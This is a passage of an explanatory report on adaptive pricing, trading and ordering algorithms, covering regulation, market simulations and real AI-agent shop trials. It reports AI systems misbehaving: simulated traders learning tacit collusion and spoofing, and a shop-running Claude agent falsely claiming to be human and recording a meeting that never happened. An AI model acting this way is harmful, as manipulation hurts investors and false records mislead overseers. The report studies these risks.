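New York's law on rent-pricing software took effect on 15 December 2025. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) applies to software that collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes this data, and recommends rents or other lease terms. Processing expressly includes using the data to train an algorithm. A landlord breaks the law by knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on such a recommendation.

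The law covers "historical or contemporaneous" prices and sets no age limit, so a product trained on ten-year-old leases could fall under it. It may also go further than the federal settlement by covering public data. HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) points out that the text does not clearly exclude such data. If public data is covered, even a landlord's private engine might be illegal if it collected advertised rents from two competitors and recommended a rent; otherwise, it could learn from those rents every night.

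California's AB 325, signed in October 2025, covers every industry. It concerns any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it is illegal to use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing another person into adopting its recommended price. The law also makes it easier to sue, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.

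AB 325 has no separate rule for training. An earlier California bill would have banned algorithms trained on competitors' nonpublic data, but it did not become law. Courts would therefore have to decide whether a model "uses" competitors' data if it learned from them long ago and no longer receives them. Davis Polk also considers it unclear whether public data count. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), legislative staff thought that public data did count and that a firm using its own software would be unaffected.

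| Rule | Competitors' data in live pricing | Competitors' data in training |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | Public data allowed; nonpublic data barred, with narrow exceptions | Nonpublic data allowed if at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Willow Bridge proposal | Nonpublic data barred | Nonpublic data barred at any age |
| New York, rents only | Barred if software combines data from two or more landlords to recommend terms | Treated the same way, at any age |
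| California, all industries | Illegal in a shared algorithm if there is a conspiracy or coercion | No separate rule |

These rules apply when firms share data, use a shared product or have an agreement, whether or not the software keeps learning. Two shops with separate self-learning engines may do none of these things. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim about pricing software used by Las Vegas hotels. HSF Kramer notes that the software used public data and that nobody had alleged coordination among the hotels. Clark and Ershov similarly conclude that a firm which adopts pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most countries, even if high prices followed.

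### Fares during an emergency

Automatic prices can also harm customers when no competitor is involved. In December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people tried to leave the surrounding district, Uber's fares there rose to as much as four times normal, with a minimum of A$100. After public criticism, the company offered free rides out of the area and refunded passengers who had paid the higher fares.

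This incident was documented, but it was not evidence of harmful learning, because a fixed formula that raises fares when passengers outnumber available drivers would have done the same. The usual argument for higher fares is that they can bring more drivers to an area, but that argument is weaker when the drivers would have to approach a siege.

A system that learned from that day might charge even more in the next emergency, because sales data don't distinguish frightened passengers who accept a very high fare from passengers who are happy to pay it. A cap prevents this only if the system cannot learn to get around the cap. Earlier in 2014, Uber had agreed with New York's attorney general to limit fares during emergencies there, based on prices from the previous 60 days.

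### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, lost money by offering too much for houses. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold houses, so each offer depended on a forecast of the resale price some months ahead. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. It then wrote down the value of the houses it held by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive, and announced in November that it would close the business.

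The forecasting model clearly contributed. Rich Barton, then chief executive, said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. A company that bases its offers on a model can also lose money even if the model's errors average out to zero. Suppose two houses are each worth $300,000, and the company follows its model in offering $290,000 for one and $310,000 for the other. If only the second owner accepts, the company overpays by $10,000 even though its average offer was right.

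House price growth slowed after a very fast spring, which made the errors more costly. But the slowdown can't fully explain Zillow's losses, since Opendoor, a rival in the same business, still made a gross profit on its sales that quarter. Zillow's management had chosen to expand quickly and had bought more houses than its contractors could renovate, which left the company exposed to falling prices for longer. In a suit that Zillow contested, shareholders also alleged that managers had added to the model's offers to win more houses.

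No public account divides the loss between these causes. Management seems to have contributed a large part, because a cautious buyer with the same forecasts would have owned fewer houses when the forecasts turned out wrong. The whole loss can be explained without online learning. A frozen model that projected the spring's growth forward would also have set offers too high, and a model that learned from completed sales would have been corrected months after making the offers.

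### How many commercial pricing engines learn in use?

Nobody has published a reliable count of pricing systems that keep learning after deployment. Adoption figures are easier to find, but they combine systems that use fixed rules, scheduled retraining and online learning. Clark and Ershov mention that the vendor Vendavo reports more than 300 deployments of its AI-based pricing software, but it's not possible to tell from that figure how many of those systems change their own parameters between releases.

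Developers' advertising suggests, but does not establish, that learning is common. According to Clark and Ershov, developers say their software trains on past data, takes in live data, and feeds the resulting sales back into its next decision. Developers also say that a large majority of customers let the software run without human intervention. But they disclose little about their algorithms and have an obvious incentive to make their products sound clever. Feeding sales back could mean that the software updates what it has learned, or only that it puts a new number into a fixed formula.

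What inspectors find can differ from what companies advertise. The AFM, for instance, found no reinforcement learning at the trading firms it investigated in 2022. Inspections of pricing software might also find none, but shops and trading firms differ enough that this is only a guess.

Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software that petrol stations use, mainly to learn whether neighbouring stations share an algorithm. The census could also record when each system's parameters last changed, which data caused the change and whether anyone checked it first. The Justice Department can already find this out about RealPage, because the settlement lets it inspect the code and demand documents on how the company trains its software, including any later changes.

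## Can a trading algorithm learn to harm the market it trades in?

Regulators know somewhat more about trading firms' software than about shops' pricing software, because they supervise many of the firms and can question them. The firms' answers suggest that machine learning is common in forecasting prices but rare in deciding what to trade. Almost all the evidence that a trading algorithm that learns could harm a market comes from simulations, where such algorithms have kept profits high by holding back their orders and have discovered manipulative tactics without being taught them.

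### How much live trading software learns

FMSB divides AI in trading into three groups. Support tools read documents and client messages without interacting with the market. Input modules, the use practitioners mention most often, forecast prices or volumes, and conventional software then decides how to use the forecasts. In the third group, AI makes part of the trading decision, such as which exchange should receive an order. Firms also limit prices, order sizes and exposure with controls that do not rely on AI.

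The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) gives a similar account, based on conversations with high-frequency traders and with hedge funds that use models to trade. Firms that used neural networks mostly ran them inside rule-based systems with a person involved. Some were experimenting with strategies that could run almost unsupervised, but many markets lacked enough good data to train them. In a survey of the whole financial sector that the Bank cites, 55 per cent of AI uses involved some autonomous decision-making and 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Neither figure measures how many systems keep learning after deployment, because a model can keep learning or stay fixed whether or not a person approves its decisions.

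A year later the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, found little evidence of advanced AI in core trading and investment. One main reason, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), was that firms thought the risks of unpredictable systems outweighed the gains. The committee expected adoption to grow, perhaps quickly, as the technology improved. It used "advanced" to mean complex deep learning, generative AI and AI agents, so its finding is compatible with the AFM's finding that most of the trading algorithms it examined in 2022 used simpler machine learning.

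Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) relies on FMSB's review for this point, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a Nasdaq order type that uses a reinforcement learning model. The order waits for a short time before it can trade, and the model adjusts the length of the wait. The approval does not show whether the model keeps learning in use or changes only when Nasdaq releases a new version.

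### A simulated market with informed traders

Dou and colleagues wanted to know what happens when several traders with private information all use reinforcement learning. They extended a standard model of trading that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period an asset trades once and then pays out its true value, v. Four kinds of participant set its price, p:

- Two or more informed traders know v. Each chooses an order, x, without seeing anyone else's.
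- Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to value, such as needing cash. Their combined order is random and averages zero.
- Other investors look only at the price and buy more when it falls below the asset's usual value, v̄. Their demand is z = −ξ(p − v̄), where ξ measures how strongly they respond.
- A market maker sees y, the total of the informed and noise orders, but cannot tell them apart. It sets the price that minimises the expected value of (y + z)² + θ(p − v)². The first term penalises it for holding a large position, and the second for setting an inaccurate price. The weight on accuracy is θ.

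An informed trader earns (v − p)x, but a larger order pushes the price towards v and reduces the profit on each unit. Suppose the asset is usually worth £100, two informed traders know that today it is worth £112, and each unit they buy raises the price by £1. (In the full model the market maker adjusts its pricing to the traders' behaviour, which this example ignores.)

| Situation | First trader buys | Second trader buys | Average price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
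|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 4 | 4 | £108 | £16 | £16 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | £106 | £18 | £18 |
| The first breaks ranks | 4.5 | 3 | £107.50 | £20.25 | £13.50 |

Both traders gain from restraint, but each could earn an extra £2.25 in one period by abandoning it.

In the simulations, Q-learning algorithms replaced the informed traders. They used the same kind of table as the pricing algorithms, with the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value as the state. Although they could not communicate, under a wide range of market conditions they earned more than traders competing with each other would have, and they did so in two ways.

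### Punishment triggered by the price

An informed trader cannot see a rival's order but can infer something about it from the price. In the example, the price averages £106 when both traders hold back. They could treat any price above £107 as a sign of cheating and respond by competing for the next two periods, which would cost each of them about £4.

Suppose noise trading moves the price by a standard deviation of 50p. A trader who cheats gains £2.25 but raises the chance of punishment from 2 to 84 per cent, at an expected cost of about £3.30, so cheating loses money on average. If the standard deviation is £5, cheating raises the chance of punishment only from 42 to 54 per cent, and the expected cost falls to about 50p, so cheating is profitable. Longer punishments would be a poor remedy, because even if nobody cheated, one would start after two in every five periods.

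Dou and colleagues prove that this kind of punishment cannot sustain restraint when there is too much noise trading. It also fails when ξ is small compared with θ, which means that investors who look only at the price have little influence. The market maker then sets the price mainly by inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed traders have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so their orders move the price too little for rivals to monitor each other.

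The simulated traders learned to punish large price deviations by trading aggressively, which left all of them earning less. This happened in the conditions where the theory allows it, with little noise and strong demand from investors who looked only at the price.

### Large orders abandoned after bad luck

Under other conditions, the algorithms did not learn to punish each other but still earned extra profits. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a bias in learning. Large orders have more variable results than small ones, and an algorithm that stops placing orders of a certain size after a bad result also stops collecting the evidence that would correct its estimate.

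Suppose the second trader in the example always buys 3 units. On average, the first trader earns £20 by buying 4 units and £18 by buying 3, and its algorithm has estimated both correctly. The algorithm has stopped exploring, considers only current profit and moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. Then noise traders buy heavily and raise the price by another £10. The order for 4 units loses £20, so the estimate for 4 units falls to £16 and the algorithm switches to buying 3. It will return to 4 only if unlucky results lower the estimate for 3 units below £16. This happens less often than the switch from 4 to 3, because the same price move costs a smaller order less.

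If noise traders had lowered the price by £10 instead, the order for 4 units would have earned £60, and the algorithm's estimate for that order would have risen to £24. The algorithm would then have kept buying 4 units, and later results would have brought the estimate back towards £20. It therefore corrects its estimate after a lucky result but may not after an unlucky one.

If the algorithm moved its estimates only a hundredth of the way towards each result, the £20 loss would reduce the estimate to £19.60 and the algorithm would keep buying 4 units. In the simulations too, profits from this bias rose with the weight given to new results, while the amount of exploration had little effect. Dou and colleagues call the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity".

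Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders, which held back without punishing aggressive rivals, are further evidence for the learning bias.

The two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the market:

| | Punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| More noise trading | Reduces extra profits and eventually ends the punishment scheme | Increases extra profits |
| Greater weight on future profits | Increases extra profits | Has little effect |
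| More informed traders | Reduces extra profits | Reduces extra profits |
| Who mainly pays | Investors who look only at the price | Noise traders |

Both mechanisms make the market less liquid, so it absorbs random orders less easily. They also make prices less informative. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness by dividing the variance of the informed traders' total order by the variance of the noise traders' order. In the example with two traders, restraint reduces this ratio by 44 per cent, and the price ends up £6 below the asset's true value instead of £4.

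It is unknown how much this would cost investors in a real market, and Dou and colleagues describe their experiment as a qualitative proof of concept. All the traders used the same algorithm with the same settings. This may matter because, in pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, differences between sellers usually weakened collusion. Dou and colleagues tried to address this concern by letting the algorithms also learn how sophisticated to be. The traders settled on less advanced methods, even though any one of them could have earned more by upgrading alone.

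That answer is not very convincing for real firms, because the people who choose their software have a strong incentive to improve it. A firm that corrected the learning bias could take profits from rivals that still had it. The firms' software is more likely to stay similar if many of them depend on the same outside model, a possibility Dou and colleagues also raise.

### The dispute over the word "collusion"

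In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling this behaviour collusion. He points out that the word normally means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, while the Wharton paper's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead. Traders must earn more together than they would by competing, and each must be able to make a short-term gain at the others' expense. This definition is practical because an investor who pays too much loses the same amount whether or not the traders intended it. It also excludes ordinary caution. Even competing traders limit their orders to avoid moving the price, like the traders in the example who buy 4 units each, so only restraint beyond that level counts as collusion.

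This defends the term "collusion" well where traders punish each other. The threat of punishment discourages a trader from deviating, much as it would in a cartel, although competition law usually requires an agreement as well. Brown's objection is stronger for the learning bias. An algorithm that has wrongly learned that large orders lose money is not cooperating with anyone, and it may behave the same way whatever its rivals do. "Shared error" would describe this better. The distinction also affects the remedy, since better learning would correct an error but might help traders sustain a punishment scheme.

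### Algorithms that discover spoofing

Spoofing means placing an order to mislead other traders and withdrawing it before it trades. Suppose an algorithm wants to sell 100 shares. It asks for £10.02 each and has a 40 per cent chance of finding a buyer in the next minute. If it finds none, it sells at £10.00. Now suppose it also posts an order to buy 1,000 shares at £10.00. This makes demand look strong, so other traders hurry to buy, and the chance of a sale at £10.02 rises to 60 per cent. Selling at the higher price earns an extra £2, so the increase of 20 percentage points is worth 40p on average.

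Someone may accept the fake order before the algorithm withdraws it. If the algorithm would then lose 1p on each unwanted share, or £10 in total, spoofing is worthwhile only when the chance of this happening is below 4 per cent. If its programmers also penalise holding unwanted stock by deducting £10 from its reward, the limit falls to 2 per cent. The algorithm can learn to spoof without any concept of deception, provided it has a reward for profit, permission to cancel orders and a market in which other traders react to the orders they see.

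*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) examines when a learning market maker would manipulate the visible list of orders. Manipulation becomes more frequent as the market maker becomes more willing to risk holding stock, and two learning market makers can coordinate their manipulation. The paper compares its conditions for manipulation with Nasdaq data and concludes that a real market could reward an algorithm for learning to manipulate. It does not show that any algorithm trading on Nasdaq has manipulated orders this way.

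David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) describes a simulation in which a trading algorithm learned to spoof. Byrd first wrote a spoofing trader by hand and trained a detector to recognise its sequences of orders. He then replaced it with a reinforcement-learning agent rewarded only for profit, which found that spoofing was the best strategy. When Byrd used the detector to change the agent's rewards and choices, it stopped spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one. The detector had been trained on a known tactic, so it might not have recognised a new kind of manipulation.

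A firm could easily miss this problem before release. Many firms test trading strategies by replaying recorded orders, but the traders in a recording cannot react to a fake order, so spoofing would earn nothing. An algorithm could therefore pass the test and learn to spoof only once it started trading in a live market.

### Could an algorithm learn to cause a crisis?

The Bank of England warned in its 2025 report that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to make it more likely. It presented this as a scenario for more autonomous future models and cited no observed case. AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes a similar possibility in a thought experiment where trading agents learn that certain sequences of actions move prices profitably. The regulator calls this scenario an extreme, not a forecast.

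The spoofing simulations give this warning some support, because they show that a reward for profit can lead an algorithm to mislead other traders. But an algorithm can try spoofing thousands of times and often gets feedback within minutes. To learn to cause a crisis, it would have to build a position that gains from falling prices, trade heavily enough to start the fall, and connect the eventual profit with the earlier steps. Real crises are too rare to provide much practice. Tran and Yu's language models failed to learn to start price wars for the same reason.

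An algorithm might learn that selling quickly at a quiet time of day makes other firms' software sell too, and that it can then buy back at a lower price. It could do this every day without causing a crisis. But if it learned the tactic in calm markets and then used it during a panic, it could cause much more damage than it had ever encountered.

### Correlated selling

Trading algorithms can also make a fall worse even when none of them trades in order to move the price. Suppose four funds own the same share, which trades at £100. Each fund's model sells its whole holding when the price falls to its own trigger, and each sale lowers the price by £2. The triggers are £97, £94, £91 and £88. Bad news takes the price to £97, the first fund sells, and the price falls to £95. The selling stops there because the next trigger is £94.

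The share then declines slowly over several months, so the fund that sold early does best. The other three retrain their models on this record and move their triggers to £97. The next time bad news lowers the price from £100 to £97, all four funds sell and the price falls to £89. If they sell one after another, they receive an average of £94 a share, although each model had learned from a sale at £97. The market has become less stable because each fund improved its own model on the evidence it had.

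Different triggers do not always prevent this. The original selling stopped because the triggers were £3 apart and each sale moved the price by only £2. If the triggers had been £2 apart, each sale would have set off the next and the price would again have fallen to £89.

Funds already sell together without learning algorithms. After war broke out in the Middle East in 2026, hedge funds reduced their net borrowing against UK government bonds by 21 per cent, or £19 billion, as some abandoned positions that many funds held. The Bank of England reports that the selling amplified price moves in some markets, but that those markets kept working. It presents the episode as an example of the risk from funds following similar strategies with borrowed money, and does not link it to AI.

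It is unclear whether AI would increase this tendency. In its 2025 report, the Bank suggests that firms might take more similar positions if they relied on the same few models or datasets. It also notes that AI could make forced sales less likely by improving risk management, and could make portfolios less alike by making investments more customised. Market participants consulted by the International Monetary Fund named herding and market concentration as the top risk from generative AI, but their answers are only evidence of opinion.

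Simulations may provide better evidence. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, describes work to find out when AI trading agents would herd and whether changing their objectives could prevent it. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, has language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. The project was still under way in June 2026.

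### Real losses and the search for a confirmed case

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of its eight servers. When the market opened, instructions from the new system activated an obsolete program on that server, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect that earlier ones had been filled. The program was not learning, so the case shows only how quickly automated trading can lose money. At roughly $10 million a minute, a further five-minute delay in shutting it down would have cost another $50 million.

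According to the SEC, employees at Two Sigma, a US investment firm, knew by 2019 that too many people could alter the stored parameters of its trading models, but the firm did not fix the problem until 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. As a result, some funds gained more than $400 million and others lost about $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the losses and in January 2025 agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

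A person changed Two Sigma's models, so this was not online learning either. But a system that learns online is authorised to change its own parameters and does so constantly. A firm that takes years to deal with an employee's unauthorised changes would probably struggle to notice a harmful change among thousands of routine ones.

Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, according to Dou and colleagues, who do not identify any firm or trade. Neither the Bank of England's 2025 report nor its March 2026 assessment names a trading system that learned on its own to manipulate a market.

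This is weak evidence that no such system exists. Traders cancel orders for many legitimate reasons, so spoofing that an algorithm has learned can look like ordinary cancellation. In 2025 the Bank listed reports of AI-related incidents only as a source it might use in future.

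## Can adaptive ordering systems cause shortages and gluts?

A supplier often sees a firm's orders but not the firm's sales, so if the firm's ordering system overreacts to a change in sales, the supplier may mistake the overreaction for real demand. This can happen even without machine learning, if the system simply updates its forecast with each week's sales.

### How small changes in demand grow

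Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that parents bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers varied a lot and the orders reaching the company varied even more. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, credits the executives with naming this pattern.

Suppose a shop orders from a wholesaler, which orders from a factory. Each business forecasts demand by averaging the last four weeks, and aims to have two weeks' forecast demand in stock or on the way. Every week, each business orders enough to replace what it sold, plus any change in its target stock. Customers have been buying 100 units a week and now start buying 110.

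In the first week the shop's forecast rises to 102.5 and its target stock rises from 200 to 205, so it orders 110 + 5 = 115 units. The wholesaler receives that order, raises its own target by 7.5 and orders 122.5. The factory raises its target by 11.25 and makes about 134. It keeps making 134 a week for four weeks, then cuts production to 100 for the next four, even though customers buy 110 a week throughout.

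A forecast that adapts faster makes the swing larger:

| Weeks in the forecast | Shop's highest order | Wholesaler's highest order | Factory's highest output | Factory's lowest output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 112.5 | 115.6 | 119.5 | 107.8 |
| 4 | 115 | 122.5 | 133.8 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 140 | 180 | 60 |
| Target never updated | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

Freezing the target eliminates the swing, but the shop's 200 units now last only 1.8 weeks. If demand kept growing, the shop would eventually run out.

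Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, are the origin of the standard formula for one stage. If demand varies randomly around a constant average, then

Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Here L is the delivery time, p is the number of periods in the forecast, and variance (Var) is the average squared distance from the mean. The formula follows from the ordering rule, in which each order equals (1 + L/p) times the latest demand, minus L/p times the demand that has just dropped out of the average. These two demands are independent, so the variance of the order equals the variance of demand multiplied by [(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)²]. Extra safety stock based on recent forecast errors can increase the variance of orders further.

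With a two-week delivery time, a four-week forecast multiplies the variance by 2.5 and a two-week forecast multiplies it by 5. If each firm sees only the orders it receives, these factors multiply along the chain. By the third stage, the variance is at least 15.6 times that of customer demand with the four-week forecast and at least 125 times with the two-week forecast. If the shop shares its customers' actual demand with every firm, these figures fall to 8.5 and 25, so sharing data reduces the amplification but does not eliminate it.

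The same trade-off applies to a forecast that moves a fixed share of the way towards each new observation. With a two-week delivery time, moving a tenth of the way makes the variance of orders about 1.4 times that of demand, while moving halfway makes it 4.3 times. Chen and colleagues also show that a firm that looks for a trend in steady demand makes its orders more variable, because it must estimate one more number. A large learned model estimates many more numbers, so its size is no reason to expect steadier orders, though it may produce them if it predicts demand better.

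### Sales that hide unmet demand

When a shop sells out, its sales records can understate demand. Suppose customers want 80 loaves on half of all days and 120 on the other half, and the shop throws away unsold bread each evening. If it starts by stocking 100 loaves a day, it sells 80 on quiet days and 100 on busy ones, an average of 90. It then cuts its daily order to that average, sells 85 on average, and cuts the order to 85. The order keeps falling towards 80.

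By then the shop loses 40 sales every busy day, yet its forecast looks perfect because it sells 80 loaves every day. This resembles the spiral-down effect in airline pricing. Excluding sold-out days from the data would not help, because only the quiet days would remain. The shop could stock 120 loaves for a week to find out how many loaves customers want, though it would waste some bread.

Online shops can also estimate unmet demand from page views. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon's researchers did this. If 400 people view an item while it is in stock and 40 buy it, and another 100 view it after it sells out, the estimate adds 10 sales to the 40 recorded. This assumes that the last 100 people would have bought the item at the same rate as the first 400. An ordinary bakery can't use this method because it has no page views.

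Shortages can also make demand look higher than it is. A shop that expects its supplier to ration a product may order more than it needs, hoping to receive a larger share. The supplier's system then learns from the inflated orders, and the extra stock may arrive after the shortage has ended.

### Amazon's trial of a learned ordering policy

Madeka and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to decide order quantities, replaying two years of Amazon's sales records. They compared it mainly with a newsvendor rule, which balances the cost of losing a sale against the cost of holding too much stock. On 19 later weeks of data, the learned policy earned 79 per cent of what a planner with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned, while the newsvendor rule earned 65 per cent. An adjusted version of the rule reached 74 per cent, which means much of the gain did not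 require reinforcement learning.

The researchers then ran a randomised trial on 10,000 real products for 26 weeks, with Amazon's existing system as the control. The learned policy reduced stock by about 12 per cent, give or take 6 points, and revenue did not change measurably. This is unusually strong evidence that a learned policy can work in a real supply chain. But the policy had learned from past records, and the paper does not describe it updating during the trial, so the result supports using reinforcement learning to build an ordering policy, not letting the policy keep learning once deployed.

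The method also assumes that Amazon's orders do not affect demand, prices or delivery times. That is reasonable for a trial on 10,000 products, but if a very large buyer used the policy for everything, suppliers might respond to its orders, and past records would be a poorer guide. The researchers warn of a related gap in their simulator, which assumed that suppliers always delivered in full. A policy that buys too much in the simulator could do well in reality, where extra stock helps when a delivery falls short.

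A later paper, *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), builds known properties of good ordering rules into the learner to restrict what such a policy can learn.

### Learning agents in the beer game

The beer game is a classroom exercise in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player decides how much to order every week, pays for leftover stock and unfilled orders, and waits about two weeks for deliveries. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Students usually produce a bullwhip effect within a few rounds.

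In work published in 2022, Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to play one of the four roles. When its teammates followed a sensible fixed rule, the agent ordered close to the ideal amounts. When they ordered the way people tend to, it did better than the fixed rule would have done in its place. The agent finished training before these games and did not learn while playing.

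In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) assigned all four roles in the game to language models, extending work they described in Harvard Business Review in 2025. The models' weights stayed fixed during play. The best set-up had costs up to 80 per cent lower than those of teams drawn from more than 100 students who had played over three years. However, students are a weak standard, and the paper does not compare the models with a simple ordering formula. The game is also widely used in teaching, so the models' training data may have included it.

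The results varied widely between games that were identical in every respect except the models' own choices. Each row below covers 30 games of 25 weeks, and variation is the standard deviation as a share of average cost:

| Players | Average cost | Cost of the worst game | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
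| Qwen-3 4B, trained on simulated supply chains | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues found the same pattern when customers bought exactly four units every week. The retailer's orders varied only a little between games, but the differences grew further up the chain and as the weeks passed. Taking a majority vote over 100 answers for each order did not help, which suggests that the models lacked a stable ordering policy and were not just making occasional slips. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) attributes the bullwhip effect to players reasoning at different depths. That may contribute, but four copies of one model also produced large swings in the constant-demand games.

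Training one shared model on the experience of all four roles cut costs by 40 per cent, but training a separate model for each role on its own costs made the chain perform worse than it did with no training. Long and colleagues conclude that firms need feedback from the whole chain. However, their best version also rewarded each role according to its own future costs, so the benefit may have come mainly from sharing one model. Either way, the finding is worrying for real supply chains, where the wholesaler and the factory usually belong to different companies that would train their models separately.

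A spending limit, which needed no training or cooperation, stopped a model that had run out of stock from placing an enormous order. It reduced average costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama. For Qwen, the paper reports a saving of 3 per cent in one place and 22 per cent in another, so the size of that saving is unclear. The limit was twice total customer demand, which real firms can't know in advance as the designers of a simulation can. If real demand tripled, the same limit could cause a shortage.

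### The forecast failures of 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic changed demand for many products within a few weeks. Georgia-Pacific, a US paper manufacturer, estimated that a household staying at home all day would use about 40 per cent more toilet paper than usual, and many people also stockpiled it. Supermarkets' forecasts were too low, while those of firms supplying offices and restaurants were too high. The forecasts all failed at the same time because they had learned from the same years of ordinary demand. MIT Technology Review reported in May 2020 that a firm supplying sauces to shops in India had to fix its automated stock system after bulk orders made its forecasts inaccurate.

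Faster learning might not have solved this. Suppose stockpiling raises weekly demand at a shop from 100 to 200 units for two weeks. Customers then use up what they have and buy only 80 a week. If the shop forecasts demand by averaging the last two weeks' sales and aims to hold two weeks of forecast demand in stock, it orders 300 units in each of the busy weeks and then nothing for three weeks. With a fixed stock target, it would have ordered 200, 200 and then 80. An adaptive forecast is useful when a change lasts, as the shift to working from home did for many months, but in March 2020 nobody could easily tell which part of the increase would last.

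Two years later some retailers had too much stock. Target, an American chain, held 43 per cent more stock in the spring of 2022 than a year earlier and had to cut prices to clear the excess. It had ordered early because of shipping delays, and customers were buying fewer household goods. These events show how badly forecasts can fail when conditions change, but there is little public evidence about which systems were still learning while in use and whether that learning made the errors larger or smaller.

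### Agents that run a shop

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model's weights were fixed, but it could write notes and read them later. It chose the products and set the prices, and the shop lost money.

Most of the agent's errors were isolated mistakes. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Its largest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes and offering them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without checking the cost. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes an instruction not to order much more than about 30 of each product, but a limit on quantity does not stop an agent from buying the wrong thing.

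The agent's memory caused other problems. After a customer pointed out that almost everyone was receiving the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end discounts, but it brought them back within days. It also recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, and used this to explain why it had been claiming to be human. The false note happened to end the strange behaviour, but a false note about a delivery could have led to weeks of bad orders.

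Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up published in December, describes how loss-making weeks became rare after the shop was given newer models, a display of what each item had cost, and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. People made these changes, so this was not learning in use, and several came at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. The agents were still easy to talk into bad deals, and a staff member had to stop them from agreeing to an illegal contract for onions.

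Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco in April 2026. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a lease costing $7,500 a month. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and fixed the mistake by calling in an employee. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, writes that Luna had forgotten its own policy and had to be reminded of it.

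The closest thing to a stock error that built up over time is in Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026), which mentions that Luna repeatedly ordered too many candles. It gives no quantities or cause. Luna might have learned from misleading notes, or it might have had no memory of its existing candles each time it ordered. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the shop was losing money by September and had no customers when an SFGATE reporter visited. Rent alone could account for much of the loss.

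These trials are useful because they involve real money and stock, but each covers only one or a few closely supervised shops. They provide good evidence that agents forget things and are easily persuaded, but almost no evidence that agents' memory makes mistaken orders grow.

### Medicines, food and the search for a traced case

A shortage of medicine can be more serious than a shortage of candles, because a patient who misses a dose may be harmed the same day and may have no substitute, while a customer who can't buy a candle can wait or choose another one. Fresh food is harder to manage than candles because extra stock spoils, so a shop can't simply hold more to avoid running out.

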